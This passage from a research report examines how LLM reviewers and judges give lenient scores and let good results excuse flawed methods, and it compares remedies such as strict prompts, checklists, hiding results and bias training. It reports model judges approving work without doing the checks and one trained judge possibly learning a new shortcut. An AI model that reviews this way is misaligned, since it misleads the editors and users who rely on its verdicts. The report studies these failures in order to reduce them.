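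Preference training probably increases superficial agreement when the user has a stake in the work, but the evidence is much weaker for a stranger's document. Training text may help set a reviewer's usual score, as OpenReviewer suggests. The choice of predicate has only a small effect on the most capable judges. A model can also approve work without any of these causes if it doesn't do the checks, as happened when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed astrophysics papers after a one-sentence request.

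The causes of outcome-based justification are less clear. Over-trust is the closest parallel, since the judge finds the right answer and then lets a claim about the outcome override it. But the claim in that experiment was an expert's verdict, not an author's reported result, and negative verdicts usually did more harm than positive ones. Rewarding final answers could teach a model to excuse bad reasoning, but this is still a hypothesis.

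## What reduces the bias, and what it costs

A remedy can make a judge better at telling sound work from flawed work, or it can just make the judge stricter with all work. Either change makes the judge reject more bad papers, so a test on bad papers alone can't show which one occurred.

Suppose a judge scores 100 sound and 100 flawed papers and passes any paper with a 6 or more. Under an ordinary prompt, sound papers average 7.5 and flawed ones 7.0, with a standard deviation of one point in each group. A harsh prompt takes two points off every score. A checking prompt makes the judge look for flaws, which lowers only the flawed papers' average, to 5.5. If the scores follow bell curves, these are the results:

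| Prompt | Sound papers passed | Flawed papers rejected | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Harsh | 31 | 84 | 0.5 |
| Checking | 93 | 69 | 2.0 |

The harsh prompt rejects 69 of the 100 sound papers and leaves the scores of sound and flawed papers only half a point apart. An editor could have got the same verdicts by keeping the ordinary prompt and raising the pass mark to 8. A test on flawed papers alone would make the harsh prompt look best because it would miss the rejected sound papers.

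### What tougher instructions change

A large part of the problem with model reviewers is that they distinguish poorly between strong and weak papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, a 2026 study of interaction effects in peer review, found that scores in fully model-written reviews barely rise with the quality of the paper. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of model reviewers, found that they apply much the same standard to accepted and rejected papers, whereas human reviewers raise more critical flaws in the rejected ones.

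Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tested whether instructions help. They had GPT-5-mini review 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. Their main prompt was already fairly strict. It told the model to be critical and included, for each possible rating, a reference paper that had received that rating from all its human reviewers. The model was to award a rating only if the new paper was better than the reference paper for that rating.

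GPT-5-mini still gave an average score of 6.86, compared with 5.70 for people. It gave about 6.0 to ICLR papers that people scored 3.5 and about 7.2 to those that people scored 7.5, so its scores rose by only about 0.3 points for each point in the human scores. Noise in the human scores explains only some of this, because a perfect judge's scores would still rise by about 0.67 points.

At a pass mark of 5, the model would have accepted 294 of the 300 papers that ICLR accepted as posters, but also 479 of the 500 that ICLR rejected. That mark is below ICLR's acceptance threshold, but even at a pass mark of 6 the model would have turned away at most about a third of the rejected papers. About 18 per cent of its ICLR ratings were below 6, and at least 17 of those went to papers the conference had accepted.

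Zhu and colleagues then tried two other prompts on the ICLR papers. One left out the reference papers. The other told the model to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed. The table shows the percentage of papers that got each rating:

| Prompt | Rated 3 | Rated 5 | Rated 6 | Rated 8 | Average rating | Rated 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
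| With reference papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 6.8 | 82% |
| Without them | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 7.3 | 97% |
| Most critical reviewer | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 5.8 | 80% |

The toughest prompt lowered the average score by a full point compared with the reference papers, but almost the same share of papers scored at least 6. It mostly turned 8s into 6s, which compressed the scores. The published distribution combines accepted and rejected papers, so it doesn't show whether the few remaining 8s went to better papers.

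The reference papers are a form of calibration on known cases. They spread out the ratings, which is necessary for separating good papers from bad, but they were not enough, since 479 rejected papers still passed.

Prompts can also change a model's scores without changing what it rewards. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared scores for versions of the same paper rewritten in different styles. In preliminary experiments, changing the reviewer prompt did not change the direction or statistical significance of any style effect. A harsh prompt may therefore leave a model's preference for polished prose intact. It can also overshoot, as when Gen-Review's negative prompts produced only failing scores.

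### Markhasin's prompt, step by step

Markhasin's PeerReviewPrompt is meant to change how the model examines a paper as well as how critical the model is. The user pastes the whole prompt into a new chat, then attaches the paper with a short request such as "Analyze the core experimental protocol". The request triggers the relevant instructions, which stay available for later questions. The prompt's length is a practical drawback, and in April 2025 Qwen's chat interface rejected it for exceeding a 10,000-character limit.

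The prompt tells the model to act as a sceptical, objective and meticulous expert. It sets the standard of a high-stakes doctoral examination, with explicit derivations and stated assumptions. Scepticism alone would probably just raise the threshold for approval. Requiring derivations could help more, because a model that has to write out a calculation may find that the numbers are wrong. Markhasin repeats the main instructions in several places in case the model loses track of them.

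The persona includes a rule against using results to justify methods. Markhasin argues that a flawed method can't produce reliable results, so the results can't validate the method. The rule makes sense when only the authors vouch for the result. But when an independent laboratory has confirmed it, as with the seed merchants' clean batches, following the rule means ignoring useful evidence about whether the procedure works.

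To separate claims from evidence, the model looks for the main claim, usually in the title, abstract, introduction and conclusions. It divides the claim into the problem, the proposed solution and whatever is new, then assesses the methods separately. In the oxygen-17 paper, the problem was the lack of affordable oxygen-17 water, and the solution was slow evaporation followed by distillation. The paper didn't clearly identify anything new. Dividing the claim this way makes the model less likely to find a weak solution credible because the problem is important.

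A plausibility check then tests whether the result is too good to be true. Would it be far better than existing alternatives? If the methods are conventional, what innovation could explain the improvement? Does the claim conflict with established science, and does the submission include calculations showing that it is feasible?

Such questions can help the model tell sound work from flawed work if extraordinary results from ordinary equipment are usually mistakes. They will also count against the rare simple method that works, so they are better used to decide how closely to examine the work than to reach a verdict. This check comes before the detailed calculation, but it doesn't hide the result, because the model has to know the claimed enrichment to find it implausible.

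For the detailed analysis, the model lists the stages of the experiment, the quantities reported for each stage, and any important quantities that are missing. If the paper omits the size of a piece of equipment, the model has to look for clues to it, such as a one-litre flask in a photograph that gives the scale.

Models need this prompting because omissions are hard to notice, as Litvak's test showed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls the same problem in AI-written clinical notes "omission blindness". A list of what is needed to repeat the experiment gives the model something to compare the paper with.

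The model next estimates what the apparatus could achieve. It chooses suitable equations, takes the inputs from the paper, and fills gaps from the figures or from standard values. Markhasin developed these instructions by guiding a model through one such analysis and then asking it to generalise the steps.

The last step compares the estimate with the claim. Estimating and comparing are the steps most likely to improve discrimination, because they should give different answers for a feasible experiment and an impossible one. For the oxygen-17 column, the claim and the estimate were so far apart that a poor guess about the glass wool didn't matter. If a claim were only twice the estimate and the inputs were uncertain by a factor of two, the comparison couldn't show whether the claim was feasible.

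Markhasin tested the whole prompt on one paper and didn't test the steps separately, so it isn't clear which of them made the difference.

### When extra false alarms are worth it

Markhasin accepted extra false alarms because he saw the model as an assistant that flags possible problems for an expert. An expert can usually dismiss a false alarm quickly, but finding a flaw the model missed means redoing the laborious work.

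Suppose 10 of 100 papers have a serious flaw. With an ordinary prompt, a model flags 5 of these and 10 of the 90 sound papers. With a stricter prompt, it flags 8 of the flawed papers and 32 of the sound ones. The model distinguishes flawed papers from sound ones equally well in both cases, with a d′ of about 1.2, so the stricter prompt has only lowered the threshold for flagging a paper.

If an expert needs half an hour to dismiss each false alarm, the 22 extra ones take 11 hours, and the expert learns of three more flaws. That is worthwhile if finding each flaw without help would take more than about three hours and forty minutes, or if missing one would do serious harm.

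The stricter prompt is a bad choice if a journal rejects every flagged paper without checking, because the journal would lose 22 more sound papers to stop three more flawed ones. Even if an expert checks the flagged papers, only one in five has a serious flaw, compared with one in three under the ordinary prompt. An expert who gets used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one.

### More elaborate prompts

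*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, JMIR AI, 2026) compared four prompting strategies. The models classified papers by the quartile in which the publishing journal ranked in its field.

The researchers tested four prompting strategies with Llama 3.3 on 80 papers. They tried each strategy at four temperature settings, which control how random the replies are. Zero-shot prompting gave the model only the request. Few-shot prompting added an example, and tree-of-thoughts prompting had the model develop and assess intermediate steps. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searched for relevant text and added it to the prompt.

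Retrieval did best, placing 35 per cent of papers in the right quarter, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Zero-shot and few-shot prompting each reached 32.5 per cent at best, only two papers fewer, and tree-of-thoughts prompting reached 30 per cent. Retrieval also had an advantage because it was the only strategy that gave the model access to the full papers, while the others used abstracts.

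The researchers also counted answers that were no more than one quarter off, and on this measure retrieval scored 78 per cent. But a model that always answered "second quarter" would score 75 per cent. At the two lowest temperatures, the extra reasoning steps in tree-of-thoughts prompting apparently led the model to give that answer every time.

Shen and colleagues then tested five models on 200 papers, using the best strategy and temperature. Between 25 and 35 per cent of the answers were exactly right, and 76 to 84 per cent were within one quarter. The models therefore had a limited ability to rank the papers. The task is only loosely related to soundness, since every paper had passed peer review and good journals publish some weak papers.

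### Checking one item at a time

A checklist could help a model distinguish sound work from flawed work by making it examine claims it would otherwise accept. The closest test found in a limited search was Alharbi's verification prompt, which almost doubled the detection of planted errors. Its instructions were to compare the numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and check that each reference to a figure or table matched its content.

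Many of the planted errors were contradictions of these kinds, so the prompt may have worked partly as a hint. Alharbi used it only on papers with planted errors, so it is unknown how many more false alarms it would raise on sound ones. A model that made many more specific criticisms could also have found more errors by chance, though vague criticism can't explain the improvement, because a review had to pinpoint each error.

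Zubeldia and colleagues' test gives stronger evidence. Detailed instructions helped Claude Opus 4.7 find more errors in astrophysics papers, while producing few clearly false criticisms of clean papers. The model seems to have become better at telling flawed papers from clean ones, although models judged many of the criticisms. The approach required the extra work of writing and running programs.

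Checking a paper one passage at a time, as OpenAIReview does, also looks promising. But that tool's good results are probably due in part to GPT-5.5, which has also done well without this procedure.

### Hiding the result

A reviewer who doesn't know the result can't use it to excuse the method. Emerson and colleagues' experiment suggests that withholding the result could help human reviewers, because those in the experiment found twice as many errors when the same trial reported no difference between treatments.

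Hiding the result is less certain to make a model more discerning. In the study by Cai and colleagues, judges were stricter when they saw an answer without its explanation, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hiding a result could likewise only make a model stricter.

A limited search found no controlled test with model reviewers. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a failed attempt. The prompt for one review left out every figure and earlier verdict and asked for an independent calculation first, but it listed two files to consult that contained the figures.

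The review still made six substantive findings that six earlier reviews of the same file had missed. One was that the report gave 71 changed labels where the data had 67. This was a single case without a control, so the new findings could have come from the request for a calculation or from reviewing the file again. In later reviews, the prompts left out the conclusions, and the reviewer was told to derive the result before reading the report. But the report was still among the files, so the reviewer could read it first.

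To hide a result properly, someone has to prepare a copy of the document that leaves out the abstract, results and conclusions, and the title if it gives the result away. This takes time. The review also needs a second stage with the full document, because the model can't check the analysis of the results until it sees them.

### Training a judge to resist distractions

Changing the judge's weights is another option. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduced the benchmark JudgeBiasBench in March 2026 and used the same set of biases to train judges. In the benchmark, a judge chooses the better of two answers, and then chooses again after a change designed to mislead it. For example, the worse answer may become longer or more confident. The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) is the share of correct choices that the change turns into mistakes:

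BSR = choices that go from right to wrong / choices that were right at first

To make training examples, the researchers had GPT-4o write additional bad answers that contained errors but had attractive features. They first trained the judge on GPT-4o's explanations of the right choices. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the judge mainly for choosing the better answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

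| Training | Correct on original pairs | Correct on altered pairs | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Same method, without the misleading answers | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| With the misleading answers | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

Training without the misleading answers removed less than half as much of the bias as training with them. However, the judge trained with them scored 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points lower on four general tests of judging than the one trained without them, although both beat the untrained model.

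The trained judge did better on the altered pairs than on the originals, which suggests it may have learned a new shortcut. In most altered pairs, only the worse answer has the attractive feature, so a judge could do well by penalising long or confident answers. Testing the judge on pairs in which the better answer is longer or more confident would show whether it ignores these features or penalises them.

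The results also provide little evidence about positive input bias. A judge that has to choose between two answers can't approve both, so the test doesn't measure leniency toward a single document. The researchers also left out fallacy oversight, the closest of the known biases to outcome-based justification, because they consider it a reasoning error, not a bias. It is unknown whether similar training would stop a judge from excusing a bad method.

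### Using a model to improve human reviews

A model can also comment on a person's review and leave the verdict to the person. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, a randomised trial covering about 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. Reviewers could use or ignore the model's feedback. According to Zhu and colleagues, 27 per cent of reviewers updated their reviews, making them 80 words longer, and assessors found the updated versions more informative. Reviewers were also more active in the later discussion with authors.

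This arrangement limits the damage from a lenient model. If the model approves a careless review, the review stays unchanged and the person still decides the score. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that reviews written with AI assistance gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers.

A longer and more informative review isn't necessarily more accurate. These results don't show whether the feedback helped reviewers find more flaws or make better decisions. The model commented on reviews, so the trial also doesn't show that it could assess the papers.

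### A procedure for one document

The following procedure combines the most promising remedies. Steps 1 and 2 use a copy of the document without its abstract, results or conclusions. The user's opinion stays hidden throughout.

| Step | Hidden from the model | Request | What counts as failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List | Results and conclusions | List each stage, its quantities and anything missing that a repeat would need | The list omits an important gap | Only reasonable |
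| 2. Estimate | Results and conclusions | Calculate what the method could produce, including from its faults alone | There is no figure, or the assumptions are missing | Tried on one paper, with the result visible |
| 3. Compare | The user's opinion | Compare the estimate with the claimed result, without changing the earlier answers | A good result makes the model withdraw an objection | Tried on one paper |
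| 4. Check | The user's opinion | Check the numbers, figures and citations, and quote the passage behind each objection | The model skips a check or invents one | Tested: instructions to check raised detection |
| 5. Verify | Not applicable: a person does this | Confirm each objection against the document and redo any calculation | The objection is wrong or too minor to matter | Only reasonable |
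| 6. Control | Which documents are sound | Repeat steps 1 to 4 on a similar sound document and a flawed one | The model objects equally to both, or to neither | Only reasonable |

Suppose the treated plot in the gardening society's report got nine hours of direct sun a day and the untreated plot got six. In step 1, the model should list these hours and point out that nobody recorded the watering. In step 2, it might assume that yield rises in proportion to sunlight, in which case the extra sun alone would raise the yield by 50 per cent. The assumption is crude, but the user can see and question it.

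Step 3 gives the model the reported gain, which was 40 per cent. Since the sun alone could account for that, the trial is no good evidence that the fertiliser worked. The model fails this step if it now treats the difference in sunlight as minor because the yield was so good.

Step 4 might show that the 40 per cent in the summary doesn't match the weights in the table. In step 5, the user recalculates the percentage and asks someone who knows the crop whether the assumption about sunlight is reasonable.

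For step 6, the user could choose one trial with matched plots and another with a known fault. A single pair can expose a model that approves or condemns everything, but it can't measure the model's accuracy. If the model rejected 8 of 10 flawed reports, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true negative rate would still run from about 49 to 94 per cent. Someone with hundreds of reports to assess could measure the rates properly, then use a minority veto or correct the approval rate statistically.
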